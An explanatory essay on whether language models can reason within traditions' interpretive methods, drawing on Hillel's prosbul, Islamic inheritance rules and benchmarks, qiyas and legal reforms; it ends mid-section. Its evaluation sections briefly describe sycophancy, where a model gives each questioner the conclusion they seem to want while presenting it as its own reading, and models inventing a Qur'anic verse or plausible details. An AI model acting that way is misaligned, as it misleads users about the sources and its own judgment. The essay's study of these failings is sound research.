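# Whether language models can reason within a tradition's own interpretive methods

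## Methods, rulings and arguments for reform from inside

Many religious and legal communities settle new questions by arguing from authoritative texts and earlier decisions. Jewish law (halakhah), Islamic jurisprudence (fiqh) and United States constitutional law all work this way. Each has its own rules about which texts count, who may interpret them and what makes an argument good. Here, "tradition" means a continuing community of argument of this kind. Members who think an inherited conclusion should change usually argue from the tradition's own texts and by its own rules, because those are the arguments their opponents will listen to.

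Large language models ("models" from here on), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write fluently in the idiom of all three traditions. Their answers often cite the right sources, lay out the opposing opinions and end in a verdict. It is much less clear whether a model can, like a reformer, produce a new argument for change that the tradition's own scholars would have to answer, or can only repeat and apply what they have already settled.

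### Rulings and the method behind them

A ruling is a conclusion the tradition has already reached, such as that a particular loan lapses or a particular animal is unclean. The interpretive method is the set of rules interpreters use to derive rulings from texts and earlier cases. Someone can know many rulings and still be very bad at applying the method.

The twelfth-century jurist Ibn Rushd wrote *Bidayat al-Mujtahid* for readers preparing for ijtihad, a qualified jurist's independent effort to derive a ruling from the sources of Islamic law. He complained that most jurists think the best lawyer is the one who has memorised the most opinions. He compared this to thinking that a cobbler is a man who owns a lot of shoes, when a customer will eventually come whose foot none of them fits.

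My Jewish Learning's *Sotah 22* explains a passage in the Talmud about reciters, men who memorised and repeated earlier teachings. The Talmud is a collection of rabbinic argument built around the law code called the Mishnah. According to one teaching in the passage, reciters "erode the world". Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, narrows the charge to reciters who issue rulings, since memorising the law does not equip anyone to apply it to a complicated case.

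Sanhedrin 17a allows a man onto the high court only if he can prove from the Bible that a reptile is clean, according to the English translation on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts. The rabbis knew that the Bible classes the reptile as unclean, but they wanted judges who could build a respectable case for a conclusion that nobody held.

### Hillel's prosbul

Under Deuteronomy 15, creditors must release their loans every seventh year. The chapter also warns them not to turn away a poor neighbour because that year is close. By the time of Hillel, a leading sage of the late first century BCE, people had stopped lending for that reason. He introduced the prosbul, a short document in which the lender declares to named judges that he hands his claims over to them, so that he can collect whenever he likes, even after the seventh year.

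The device relies on an exception in Mishnah Shevi'it 10:2, which Drisha's *Shemitah in the Mishna* (2021) translates. Loans against collateral do not lapse, and neither do loans whose documents the lender has entrusted to a court. Rothkoff explains the reasoning in the encyclopedia entry *Prosbul*. The verse orders the creditor to release whatever of his is "with thy brother". A court is a corporate body, not an individual "brother", so the command does not apply to a debt that the court is collecting. Hillel then let the lender make a prescribed declaration instead of handing over the bond, and the law treats the debt as if the court held it.

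Rothkoff calls this "a slight extension" of the precedent. That is true of the drafting, but the effect was large. The debtor had to own some land, but a flowerpot was enough, and the creditor could temporarily transfer a small plot to him to meet the requirement. Nearly any lender could therefore use paperwork to avoid the release of nearly any debt.

In the Mishnah, Hillel gives none of this reasoning. He sees people refusing to lend and enacts a remedy. According to a line in the Jerusalem Talmud, as translated at Dafyomi.co.il, the enactment gained its support from the Torah when Hillel made it. The prosbul is therefore partly an argument and partly legislation, and later interpreters may have contributed much of the textual case for it.

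Later rabbis disagreed about what entitled Hillel to do this. In *Gittin 36*, a passage of the Babylonian Talmud, they ask how he could ordain that a debt stands if the Torah cancels it. Abaye, Rava's usual opponent, replied that the Torah no longer cancelled debts in Hillel's day. He relied on a reading that ties the release of money to the release of land, which had lapsed. The rabbis had kept debt cancellation going on their own authority, as a reminder of the biblical law. On this account, Hillel changed only a rabbinic rule.

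To answer the follow-up question of how the rabbis could impose a cancellation that the Torah did not require, Rava appealed to a court's power to expropriate property. Torah In Motion's *Making the Pruzbul Work* applies his principle to Hillel as well: courts may declare assets ownerless, so Hillel could act even against a biblical law.

Samuel, about a century before them, called the device an "assumption" on the judges' part (the rabbis go on to argue over whether his word meant that or "convenience") and promised to abolish it if he ever had the standing. He would have needed high standing, because one court can annul another's decision only if it surpasses that court in wisdom and numbers. Rav Nahman wanted instead to treat every loan as covered, even without a document.

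Posen Library's *Bavli Gittin* treats the Babylonian discussion as revisionist history. In its account, the rabbis in earlier sources from Palestine saw the prosbul as uprooting a law of the Torah and tolerated it, and the Babylonians recast it as a return to what the Torah had required all along. This probably overstates the contrast a little, since in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Sheviit 10:2* a rabbi from the Palestinian side also asks whether Hillel would institute anything against the Torah.

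### Four tasks of rising difficulty

One could ask at least four different things of a person or model that seems to know this material. The sorting below is provisional and meant for comparing tests of models. It is not recognized in the literature or in any of the traditions.

| Task | What it demands | With the prosbul |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | State a ruling or source that already exists | Does a loan with a prosbul survive the seventh year? (Yes, by Shevi'it 10:3.) |
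| Application | Use a settled rule on facts it plainly covers | A lender puts next month's date on her prosbul. Does it protect her loans? (No, a postdated prosbul is void.) |
| Extension | Carry a rule or its reason to a case no authority has decided | Bonds left with a court survive. Does a loan survive if the lender keeps the bond and only makes a declaration to the judges? |
| Revision | Argue, by the tradition's own method, that a settled ruling should change | Loans lapse in the seventh year and the poor can no longer borrow. Should loans go on lapsing? |

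Extending a rule is harder than applying it because somebody has to decide what the reason behind the rule was. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Pruzbul* describes a medieval disagreement over such a reason. Rashi, the best known of the Talmud's commentators, held that the prosbul appoints the court as principal collector of the debt. Another commentator, the Rash, started from the odd requirement that the debtor own land. He argued that the creditor has a lien on that land, and that the lien, much like a pledge, makes the debt close to one whose collection has already begun. Their explanations, one based on the court and the other on something like collateral, match the two exceptions listed together in Shevi'it 10:2. A new case, such as a debtor with plenty of money and no land, could come out differently depending on which commentator one follows. Islamic jurists have a detailed theory of how to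 extend rules, called qiyas, and casuistry, which decides disputed cases by comparing them with settled ones, depends on this step throughout.

The line between extension and revision is not sharp. Hillel's mechanism extends the rule about court-held bonds, but its result comes close to revising the rule about loans. On Abaye's account, it revised only a rabbinic rule.

How a question is sorted also depends on when it is asked. The question in the extension row was open before Hillel, but a model can now answer it by retrieval because the answer is in every edition of the Mishnah. Famous past reasoning is therefore a poor test of a model's ability to reason.

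### What makes an argument for reform internal

An argument for reform is internal when it starts from premises the tradition accepts, proceeds by steps the tradition allows, and reaches a conclusion that departs from a settled ruling.

The condition on premises excludes critics who bring their standards from outside the tradition. Walzer (1985), in *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, compares such a critic to a missionary, whose listeners must convert before they can understand his criticism. His own model is the "connected critic", who argues with his fellows from principles they already hold. Walzer argues that this kind of criticism need not be timid, because a society's ideals always promise more than its practice delivers. The middle classes of the French Revolution used "equality" in a limited sense, chiefly to mean equality before the law and careers open to talent. But the word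 also had broader meanings, which later radicals used against the people who had made it a slogan.

Walzer also retells the Talmudic story that best explains the condition on steps. Rabbi Eliezer, outvoted by the other sages, calls for miracles to prove him right. A carob tree flies through the air, a stream runs backwards, and finally a voice from heaven declares that he is right about the law. Rabbi Joshua replies, "It is not in heaven!" Eliezer may well have been correct, but he lost because the sages did not recognise a miracle as a step in legal argument.

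According to the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, the moves a tradition recognises are a product of its history. *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) reports that he defines a tradition as an argument extended through time about authoritative texts and voices. The standards for judging the argument develop within it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* quotes him as saying that mastery of a tradition is partly "a matter of knowing how to go further". If he is right, competence in a tradition includes knowing how to revise it, and a model that could only retrieve and apply what the tradition already contains would lack part of that competence.

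An argument can meet all three conditions and still fail. Posen Library's *Conflicting Interpretations of the Law* includes Ravina's attempt at the reptile problem. He argues that a snake is pure even though it kills and so adds to the impurity in the world, since corpses are impure. A creeping animal does not kill, so it should be pure all the more. The premises are orthodox, and the rabbis constantly argue in this form, from the harder case to the easier. The reply is that a thorn can kill too, so a snake's killing has no bearing on its purity. Ravina's argument got an answer, but the law did not change. A model, too, only has to make an argument that gets an answer, which is a much lower bar than persuading the rabbis.

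The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered two tests for choosing among arguments that meet the minimum standard. He compared a judge to a novelist who must write the next chapter of a book that others began. Cass Sunstein's summary, quoted in Legal Planet's *Dworkin Does Dallas* (2013), is that the new chapter must fit the existing material and also justify it by making the whole book as good as it can be. The prosbul fits the exception for court-held bonds, though Samuel presumably thought the fit too loose. Its justification is the problem Deuteronomy warned about, that a release meant to help the poor was leaving them with nobody to borrow from.

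One objection to the definition is that it refers to what "the tradition" accepts, when members of a tradition disagree about that. Abaye and Rava justify Hillel's enactment on different grounds, and a reformer who wanted to do the same to a plainly biblical debt law could cite Rava's principle but not Abaye's defence. Members also disagree about who may contradict whom. *Berakhot 19b*, a study of how editors shaped the Talmud, distinguishes traditionalist editors, who held that a later rabbi could contest a sage of the Mishnah's era only by siding with another such sage, from editors who did not accept that limit. American lawyers have a similar disagreement. An originalist, who holds that the Constitution's meaning was settled at its adoption, will reject an argument from evolving values that a living constitutionalist accepts.

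Dworkin made a related objection to Walzer, that without a correct moral theory people will never agree on which interpretations are better. Walzer replied that even with such a theory people would disagree about what it means, and that they can still rule out many bad readings. His reply is good enough for judging a model, but a verdict of "valid in Jewish law" is incomplete unless it names the school, because an argument may be valid for one school and invalid for another.

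### Recall and derivation in a model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the word or fragment that actually comes next in an enormous quantity of writing. Further training teaches it to answer questions. The model can reproduce a passage that recurs often in its training text almost word for word, though it doesn't store the Talmud as a file, and it can restate a line of reasoning in fresh words. Suppose a model, asked to defend the prosbul, produces Abaye's point about land and money. That would be impressive from a student who had never seen Gittin 36, but it proves little from a model, whose training text very probably contained translations of the passage and many lectures on it. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but this doesn't settle whether they reasoned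 their way to the answer, since the written reasoning may be recalled as well.

Researchers call a test contaminated when its answers, or close discussions of them, are in the model's training data. To reduce contamination, testers can write unpublished questions, change the facts of known ones, or use disputes that arose after the training data ends. Tests that ask a model to argue for revising a tradition are the hardest to protect, because reformers publish their arguments. A live controversy may have decades of published arguments on both sides, and a model can look like a reformer by paraphrasing them.

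Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adopt the view its user appears to hold. A sycophantic model may give a progressive questioner a permissive conclusion and a conservative questioner a strict one, presenting each as its considered reading of the sources. A tester who poses as only one kind of questioner will not notice this. Arguing both sides on request, however, is a legitimate skill, as the reptile test shows.

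Qualified rabbis, jurists and constitutional scholars are scarce and slow, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. The judge may have learned from much the same text as the model it grades, and may share its blind spots. If the answer key is a list of settled rulings, the judge will mark every argument for revision as a mistake, including arguments like Hillel's. Researchers can check its grades against a sample from human experts, though the experts' own grades may depend on their school.

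## Dividing an estate under Islamic law

Inheritance is the part of Islamic jurisprudence closest to arithmetic. A few verses in the fourth chapter of the Qur'an assign fractions of an estate to particular relatives, and jurists built a procedure around them that a computer can run. If a language model can follow any interpretive method at all, it should therefore be able to follow this one.

### Shares, exclusion and reduction

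A jurist begins by listing the surviving relatives. Some have fixed shares, which depend on who else is alive. A wife, for example, takes a quarter of her husband's estate, or an eighth if he left children. Others, mostly male relatives on the father's side, are residuaries, who take whatever remains after the fixed shares are paid. *QIAS 2025* (Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample question with both kinds of heir. A man leaves 12,000 dirhams and is survived by a wife, two daughters and a full brother. The wife takes an eighth (1,500), the daughters share two-thirds (8,000), and the brother gets the remaining 2,500.

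If the man had also left a son, the brother would have received nothing. A son excludes brothers and uncles, and in general a nearer relative excludes a more distant one in the same line.

The fixed shares don't always add up to the whole estate. When they fall short and there is no residuary heir, the surplus goes back to the heirs, usually excluding the spouse, in proportion to their shares. When they exceed the estate, jurists reduce every share proportionally, a method called 'awl.

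Suppose a woman dies leaving a husband, two full sisters and her mother. She had no children, so her husband's share is 1/2. The sisters jointly claim 2/3. The mother claims 1/6, because the dead woman had more than one sibling. Together that makes

1/2 + 2/3 + 1/6 = 3/6 + 4/6 + 1/6 = 8/6.

The jurist keeps the numerators and changes the denominator from six to eight. The husband gets 3/8, the sisters 4/8 and the mother 1/8. With an estate of 24,000 dirhams, the original claims come to 32,000, so each heir receives a quarter less, and the husband gets 9,000 instead of 12,000.

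### Seven models and a thousand questions

*Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in Arabic. A Gemini model wrote the questions from fatwas (jurists' answers to questions) on the website IslamWeb, and four experts in Islamic studies reviewed them. Each question had six options and one correct answer, so guessing would score about 17%. Advanced questions involved more heirs, partial exclusions or several generations.

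| Model | Beginner (%) | Advanced (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 94.4 | 92.4 | 93.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 91.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 86.8 | 61.2 | 74.0 |
| LLaMA 3 (Meta) | 57.8 | 39.8 | 48.8 |
| Fanar (Arabic-focused) | 60.4 | 35.8 | 48.1 |
| Mistral (Arabic-focused version) | 58.6 | 30.4 | 44.5 |
| ALLaM (Arabic-focused) | 58.0 | 27.8 | 42.9 |

The two top-scoring models, which both reason at length before answering, lost only two points on the harder questions, while GPT-4.5, which does not, lost more than 25. Small models that specialised in Arabic still did poorly.

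The researchers then examined 142 questions that every model scoring below 50% had got wrong. Gemini missed only 13 of these. For ALLaM, Fanar and LLaMA, misreading the scenario accounted for less than 5% of the errors, and wrong rules for 38% to 48%. Fanar, for instance, let a son exclude the dead man's mother, who should keep a sixth. Failures in the later adjustments, such as 'awl, made up another 44% to 54%. The rest were arithmetic errors. ALLaM, for example, correctly gave a wife an eighth of 24,000 but calculated it as 6,000.

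Some errors came from missing knowledge. LLaMA supported one answer with a Qur'anic verse that does not exist. When asked for the Maliki school's rule on an heir of undetermined sex, Gemini gave the Shafi'i school's rule.

Some models also gave faulty reasoning for correct answers. Bouchekif and colleagues read the justifications in a sample of 40 correct answers and found basic errors in 27.5% of ALLaM's, 32.5% of Fanar's and 47% of LLaMA's, while Gemini's were sound. In one justification, LLaMA gave half the estate to the siblings and two-thirds to the daughters, which is more than the whole estate, but still chose the correct option.

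The researchers presume that the IslamWeb fatwas were in the models' training data. This makes the weak models' failures more surprising and the strong models' success harder to interpret.

### The shared tasks of 2025 and 2026

The same group, based in Qatar, ran a public competition, *QIAS 2025*, with 22,000 inheritance questions, roughly half from fatwas and half from an online inheritance calculator. The winning team scored 97.2% with Qwen3-4B, a small open model it had trained further on classical inheritance texts and then on the competition's questions. AlDahoul and Zaki placed third, scoring 92.7% with a majority vote of o3 and two Gemini models (*Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases*, 2025). On its own, o3 scored 92.3% on the validation questions and 88.4% on the final test. GPT-4o's score rose from 57.5% to 70.1% when the prompt set out the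 jurist's steps.

The 2026 competition dropped multiple choice. *MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026) presents 12,500 cases built with the calculator. Models had to write out the whole solution: who inherits, who is excluded, the initial shares, any adjustment and the final division. They earned partial credit for each stage. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.901 out of 1, and every open model scored below 0.45.

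Partial credit makes that 0.901 look better than it is. Gemini identified the heirs perfectly in 390 of the 500 test cases. It also got the shares right in 373 of those, and the heirs, shares and adjustment were all correct in 372, so roughly a quarter of the cases contained an error. The marking was also lenient, because a share counted as correct if it was within 0.1 of the right figure. For example, a model could give a wife a sixth instead of an eighth without losing marks.

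If the deceased has siblings, the mother's share falls from a third to a sixth, even when the father's presence excludes the siblings from inheriting. Some of the weaker models still gave her a third. They quoted the part of Qur'an 4:11 that sets that share but missed the exception immediately after it.

*QIAS 2026* (Bouchekif, Eltanbouly and colleagues, 2026) reports that sixteen teams took part in the final phase. The winners scored 0.935 with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that looked up relevant material before answering. *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (2026) says they generated 100,000 synthetic cases for the model and checked its output with fixed rules. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model named in the overview, scored 0.84 with prompting alone. The older Gemini scored higher, but the teams used different prompts, so these scores are weak grounds for ranking the two models.

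The runner-up, which scored 0.931, is more informative. Its model only read the Arabic and extracted the list of relatives, and an ordinary rule-based program applied all the legal rules. The calculator that supplied the answer key is the same kind of program. Some test cases involve up to twelve categories of relative, and a model is unlikely to have seen many of those exact families before, so the good scores probably show models carrying out a legal procedure and not just remembering answers. But jurists finished developing that procedure long ago, so of the four tasks, this one is application.

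### The dispute over 'awl

No verse of the Qur'an mentions proportional reduction. Tradition credits it to Umar, the second caliph, who ruled from 634 to 644. Faced with a husband and two sisters whose shares came to 7/6, he reportedly said that he did not know which of them God had put first. In one version, a companion compared the heirs to creditors. If a man leaves six dirhams and owes three to one person and four to another, they divide the money into seven parts. Umar had a rule for each heir's share but none for shares that added up to more than the estate, so proportional reduction extended the existing rules.

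Ibn Abbas, a cousin of the Prophet and a leading early authority on the Qur'an, rejected 'awl. In the traditional reports, he argues that God, who can count the grains of sand in the desert, would not have assigned shares that add up to more than the whole estate, so some heirs must have priority. A husband's share drops from one fixed fraction to another when there are children, but a sister with a brother loses her fixed share and becomes a residuary, who inherits from what is left after the fixed shares. Ibn Abbas concluded that heirs like her should bear the shortfall. The husband therefore keeps his 1/2 and the sisters take the remaining 1/2, whereas under 'awl they would get 3/7 and 4/7.

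Sunni jurists followed Umar. Twelver Shi'i law, the law of the largest Shi'i community, rejects 'awl and divides this estate as Ibn Abbas did. The shares in the earlier example would also be different. In Twelver law a mother excludes sisters completely, so the husband and the mother would take half each.

The answer key for the 2026 competition contains only the majority Sunni position, which *QIAS 2026* lists as a limitation. An answer that follows Ibn Abbas might still earn partial credit by accident, because his figures differ from Umar's by only 0.07. If the 0.1 tolerance applies to the final division as written, the answer would pass that stage but lose marks for failing to declare an 'awl.

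Bouchekif and colleagues found that, like the answer key, the four models whose errors they analysed (ALLaM, Fanar, LLaMA and Gemini) all defaulted to the majority opinion in disputed cases. One question was whether a mother may favour one of her children in inheritance. The researchers thought the best answer would have mentioned the minority opinion of Ahmad ibn Hanbal, founder of the Hanbali school, that a parent may, while alive, give more to a child who is very poor or ill.

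Tests can allow for disagreement between schools of law. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) includes 800 questions in which each of the four options is a valid ruling from a different school, and it uses a model's choices to detect which school the model favours. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) draws on 38 legal texts from several schools. But choosing among four existing rulings, as *IslamicMMLU* requires, does not show that a model can derive a new one.

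### Egypt's obligatory bequest

A man has two sons, and one of them dies before him, leaving a child. When the man dies, his surviving son excludes the grandchild and takes everything, including the share the child's father would have inherited.

Egypt changed this outcome in its Law of Will of 1946. It was the first Islamic country to do so by statute, according to Muda and Jusoh (2005), in *Peruntukan undang-undang wasiat wajibah di Mesir dan Selangor*, a comparison with the Malaysian state of Selangor. The form of the argument mattered. Egypt had replaced Islamic rules in most areas of law during the nineteenth century but kept them for the family, and Abu-Odeh (2004), in *Modernizing Muslim Family Law*, observes that opponents of family-law reform often call it un-Islamic, a charge that is hard to dismiss. A statute that simply gave grandchildren a share would have contradicted the rule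 of exclusion. The reformers used the law of bequests instead:

1. Qur'an 2:180 prescribes a bequest to parents and near relatives for anyone who leaves property. The wording is that of a duty, much like the wording on fasting a few verses later.
2. Most jurists hold that the later verses on fixed shares cancelled this duty. A minority, including Ibn Hazm in eleventh-century Spain, held that they cancelled it only for relatives who inherit.
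3. A grandchild whom an uncle excludes is a near relative who does not inherit, so the grandfather owes the child a bequest. A saying of the Prophet forbids bequests to heirs, but the excluded grandchild isn't one.
4. If the grandfather dies without making the bequest, he leaves a duty unfulfilled, and a court can carry it out from his estate, as it would pay a debt.
5. Bequests may not exceed a third of the estate. The grandchild therefore receives what the dead parent would have inherited, up to a third.

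On an estate of 120,000 pounds, the dead son would have taken 60,000. The cap reduces this to 40,000, and the surviving son inherits 80,000 instead of the whole estate. The rule of exclusion stays in place, and the third step depends on it. Hillel's prosbul similarly left the release of debts in law while sparing lenders its effect.

Scholars still disagree about the argument. *A Comparative Study on Legislative Provisions for Obligatory Bequest* reports that supporters also cite Qur'an 4:8, on providing for relatives and orphans who are present when an estate is divided. According to *A comparative analysis of the obligatory bequest within Muslim countries*, critics object that the Egyptian act conflicts with the Islamic system of inheritance. Their strongest objection would probably be to the amount, because Ibn Hazm did not tie the bequest to the dead parent's share, and a bequest calculated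 that way looks a lot like an inheritance. But critics still have to answer the argument, since its premises are a verse of the Qur'an, a known juristic opinion and the accepted limit on bequests.

A test question might ask for a grandchild's share when a man leaves a son and the child of a dead son. Under the majority rules, the correct option is "nothing". A model can get full marks for picking it without noticing a problem, while a model that picks "one third" is marked wrong even if it has worked out all five steps for itself. Asking for a written solution, as the 2026 competition did, doesn't help much, because the graded answer has places for heirs, excluded relatives, shares and adjustments, but none for a bequest that the grandfather should have made.

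The testers could add the Egyptian rule to the answer key, but a model could then earn credit by recalling an eighty-year-old statute. To give credit for reasoning, they would need a problem that no legislature or jurist has solved. They would also need someone qualified to judge the argument, because there would be no correct fraction to check the answer against.

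## Analogy in Islamic law

Few questions in Islamic law have a formula like the one for dividing an estate. The Qur'an contains only a few hundred verses on legal matters, and people have always asked jurists about things those verses don't mention. Sunni jurists answer from four main sources. They look first to the Qur'an, and then to the Sunna, the Prophet's example, known through hadiths, reports of what he said and did. They also treat a point as settled by consensus if the qualified jurists of an age all agreed on it. When these three sources leave a question open, most jurists turn to analogy, or qiyas.

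Ijtihad, the jurist's own effort to derive a ruling, includes analogy (qiyas), but also deciding whether a hadith is genuine or how two verses fit together. Qiyas is the easiest part of ijtihad to turn into a test for models, because jurists long ago broke it down into components.

### The four parts of qiyas

The textbook example starts from wine.

| Part | Arabic term | In the example |
|---|---|---|
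| Original case | asl | Grape wine, which Qur'an 5:90 tells believers to avoid |
| New case | far' | Beer |
| Reason | 'illah | It intoxicates |
| Ruling | hukm | Muslims may not drink grape wine, so they may not drink beer |

Almost all the difficulty is in the third row, identifying the 'illah, the feature that makes the ruling apply. Wine comes from grapes, is often red, and intoxicates, and the jurist has to show that it is prohibited because it intoxicates. If he chose "comes from grapes" instead, the prohibition would cover grape juice but not beer.

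The 'illah also differs from the purpose of a rule, which isn't enough to determine the cases the rule covers. The purpose of letting travellers break the Ramadan fast is to spare them hardship, but jurists generally treat the journey itself as the 'illah because hardship varies from person to person and is hard to measure. A comfortable traveller may therefore break his fast, while a porter who carries loads all day in his home town can't claim the traveller's allowance.

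Wine is a slightly misleading example because, under a well-known hadith, every intoxicant is wine and all wine is unlawful. Most jurists could therefore prohibit beer directly from a text. Hashish, which spread through the Middle East in the thirteenth century, was a harder case, and many jurists prohibited it by analogy with wine. Al-Qarafi, a Maliki jurist in Cairo, also condemned it but thought the analogy failed, since hashish disturbs the mind without producing the elation of drink. He therefore held that the judge should decide the penalty for its users, instead of applying the fixed punishment for drinking wine.

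### How jurists find the reason, and who refuses to look

Sometimes a text states the 'illah. The Prophet explained that a cat does not make water impure because cats are always going about among people, and jurists could extend that ruling to other small animals that live in houses. More often the texts give a ruling without a reason. The jurist then lists the features that might explain it and eliminates them one by one, and jurists disagree about which feature remains.

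The best-known case is a hadith about bartering gold, silver, wheat, barley, dates and salt. It requires anyone who trades one of these goods for the same good to exchange equal amounts on the spot. Hanafi jurists concluded that the rule applies to these goods because people sell them by weight or volume. Shafi'i jurists decided that it applies because gold and silver are money and the other four are food. Maliki jurists held that it applies to the four foods because they are staples that people can store.

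Suppose a trader swaps one kilogram of iron for two. A Hanafi jurist forbids the swap because iron is sold by weight, while a Shafi'i jurist allows it because iron is neither food nor money. The Shafi'i forbids an unequal swap of pomegranates because they are food, but a Maliki jurist allows it because they are not a staple that people store. All three derive their rulings from the same sentence by a respectable procedure.

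Jurists disagree even about the wine example. Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, and his student Abu Yusuf took the Qur'an's word for wine to mean only the fermented raw juice of grapes. They held that God prohibited that substance itself, in any amount, and that intoxication was not the 'illah. They allowed some other fermented drinks, such as those made from honey or wheat, as long as the drinker did not get drunk. Another of Abu Hanifa's students, Muhammad al-Shaybani, prohibited these drinks in any quantity, and later Hanafis adopted his position.

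The Zahiri school, which keeps to the apparent meaning of the texts, rejects qiyas. Its chief spokesman, Ibn Hazm, argued that the Qur'an declares the religion complete, that God has no need of reasons, and that people may do whatever the texts do not prohibit. On this view, a jurist who extends a prohibition by analogy is adding to God's law.

Ibn Hazm rejected analogy (qiyas) even where the inference seems obvious. Qur'an 17:23 tells people not to say "uff", a mild expression of annoyance, to their parents. Most jurists infer that people may not hit their parents either. Ibn Hazm thought that this prohibition covers only saying "uff", and he ruled out hitting because the same verse commands kindness to parents. Twelver Shi'i jurists also reject qiyas in general, although many of them will extend a ruling when the text states the reason for it.

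The same analogy can be sound to a Shafi'i, mistaken to a Hanafi and illegitimate to a Zahiri. If a test asks a model to draw an analogy as a Zahiri would, the correct answer is to decline to draw one, because Zahiris reject analogy as a method of legal reasoning.

### Tunisia's case against polygamy

Reformers have often relied on forms of ijtihad other than qiyas. Habib Bourguiba's government issued Tunisia's Code of Personal Status in August 1956, a few months after independence. The code banned polygamy, on pain of a year in prison, a fine or both. Its defenders argued from two verses in the same chapter of the Qur'an:

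1. Qur'an 4:3 lets a man marry up to four women, but tells him to marry only one if he fears that he will not treat them justly.
2. Qur'an 4:129 tells men that they will never be able to treat their wives justly, however much they want to.
3. Every man therefore has reason to fear the injustice that 4:3 describes.
4. The permission in 4:3 depends on a condition that nobody can meet, so a man may marry only one wife.

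The argument predates 1956. Around 1900, the Egyptian reformer Muhammad 'Abduh argued that the two verses together leave very little room for polygamy. The argument is revision because it involves no new case and no 'illah, and it reinterprets a permission that jurists had accepted for over a thousand years.

Traditional scholars reply that the verses concern different kinds of justice. In 4:3, justice means equal treatment in things a husband controls, such as money, housing and the nights he spends with each wife, while in 4:129 it means equal love, which nobody controls. They cite a hadith in which the Prophet divides his time equally among his wives and asks God not to blame him for what is beyond his power. They also point to the rest of 4:129, which tells a man not to turn away from one wife so completely that he leaves her in suspense, an instruction that would be pointless if he could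 have only one wife.

Reformers can answer that both verses use the same Arabic verb for acting justly, so anyone who gives it two meanings must explain why. But the end of 4:129 provides an explanation, and the traditional reading is probably the better account of the two verses taken alone. The reformers' second argument doesn't depend on the condition being impossible to meet. The law permits polygamy but does not require it, and many jurists allow a ruler to restrict a permitted act that causes harm. This argument is easier to defend, but it bases the ban on the state's authority, much as Rava based Hillel's enactment on the authority of the courts, so a later government could lift it.

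The first argument meets all the conditions for an internal argument for reform, and traditional scholars had to answer it. But it has been in print for more than a century, so a model that connects 4:3 with 4:129 may only be recalling it.

### IslamicLegalBench

The most ambitious test of models on this material is *IslamicLegalBench*, which Elmahjub and colleagues released in February 2026. An associate professor of law who specialises in Islamic jurisprudence read 38 legal works and wrote 271 questions with answers. The works span 1,200 years and seven schools: the four Sunni schools that survive today, the Zahiris, and the Twelver and Zaydi branches of Shi'ism. The team turned the questions into 718 items covering 13 types of task. To limit contamination, the team favoured works that circulate less on the web and has kept 80% of the items unpublished.

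Nine models answered in English without searching for information: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 235B, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-120B. For most tasks, the prompt gave the book's title, author, school and page number, but not the passage. Each model was tested twice, once with only the question and once with a few worked examples added.

OpenAI's o3 then compared each response with the reference answer and marked it correct, partly correct, incorrect or a refusal. To check its grading, two experts in Islamic law graded 140 responses to the harder tasks without seeing o3's marks or each other's. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73. Kappa allows for agreement by chance and reaches 1 when two graders never differ, so 0.73 is fairly good. o3's kappa was 0.78 with one expert and 0.84 with the other.

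GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 67.65% with examples. The table shows the share of fully correct answers for GPT-5, the model with the second-highest overall score with examples, and the weakest model overall. Each cell gives the figure without examples first, then the figure with them.

| Task | Items | GPT-5 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a book covers a topic (yes or no) | 267 | 85.8 / 93.6 | 76.0 / 90.6 | 79.4 / 97.8 |
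| List the conditions for a valid contract or act | 34 | 44.1 / 47.1 | 55.9 / 38.2 | 2.9 / 8.8 |
| Identify the 'illah of a ruling | 63 | 82.5 / 77.8 | 77.8 / 74.6 | 28.6 / 34.9 |
| Apply a rule to new facts | 12 | 75.0 / 50.0 | 83.3 / 58.3 | 33.3 / 50.0 |
| Compare positions across schools | 5 | 20.0 / 60.0 | 40.0 / 60.0 | 0.0 / 20.0 |
| Connect a ruling with a legal maxim | 17 | 76.5 / 70.6 | 76.5 / 76.5 | 58.8 / 52.9 |

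The most important figure for qiyas is GPT-5's 82.54% on identifying the 'illah, or 52 correct answers out of 63. Claude scored a similar 83.33% on applying a rule to new facts, but this was 10 correct answers out of only 12, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 95%. Its score fell to 58.33% with examples, a difference of three questions.

The five questions comparing schools can't support any conclusion about a model, yet they strongly affect the overall scores. Each overall score is an unweighted average of the 13 tasks, so those five questions count for as much as the 267 yes-or-no ones. GPT-5 gained 2.2 points overall when it had examples, but the whole gain came from two more correct answers on the comparison of schools. Without that task, its average would have fallen slightly.

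Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that examples barely help and that models need more Islamic legal texts in their training. They write in their summary that only two of the nine models gain more than one point from examples, but their results show that four do. The weakest model gains the most, 4.2 points, though even these gains are small.

### Why models did better on reasons than on lists

The researchers sorted the tasks by how hard they would be for a human scholar. They rated listing conditions "moderate" and identifying the 'illah "high", but the models did much better at identifying the 'illah. Small samples don't explain the difference, since across all the questions at each level, GPT-5 without examples got 75 of the 97 "high" questions right and only 61 of the 112 "moderate" ones.

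Elmahjub and colleagues think that listing conditions requires exact recall of a particular text, which the models lack, so the models invent plausible details to fill the gaps. A question about reasons lets them argue at length from general principles, which makes them look more competent than they are. The researchers illustrate this with two answers Claude gave about the same Hanafi manual, al-Quduri's *Mukhtasar*.

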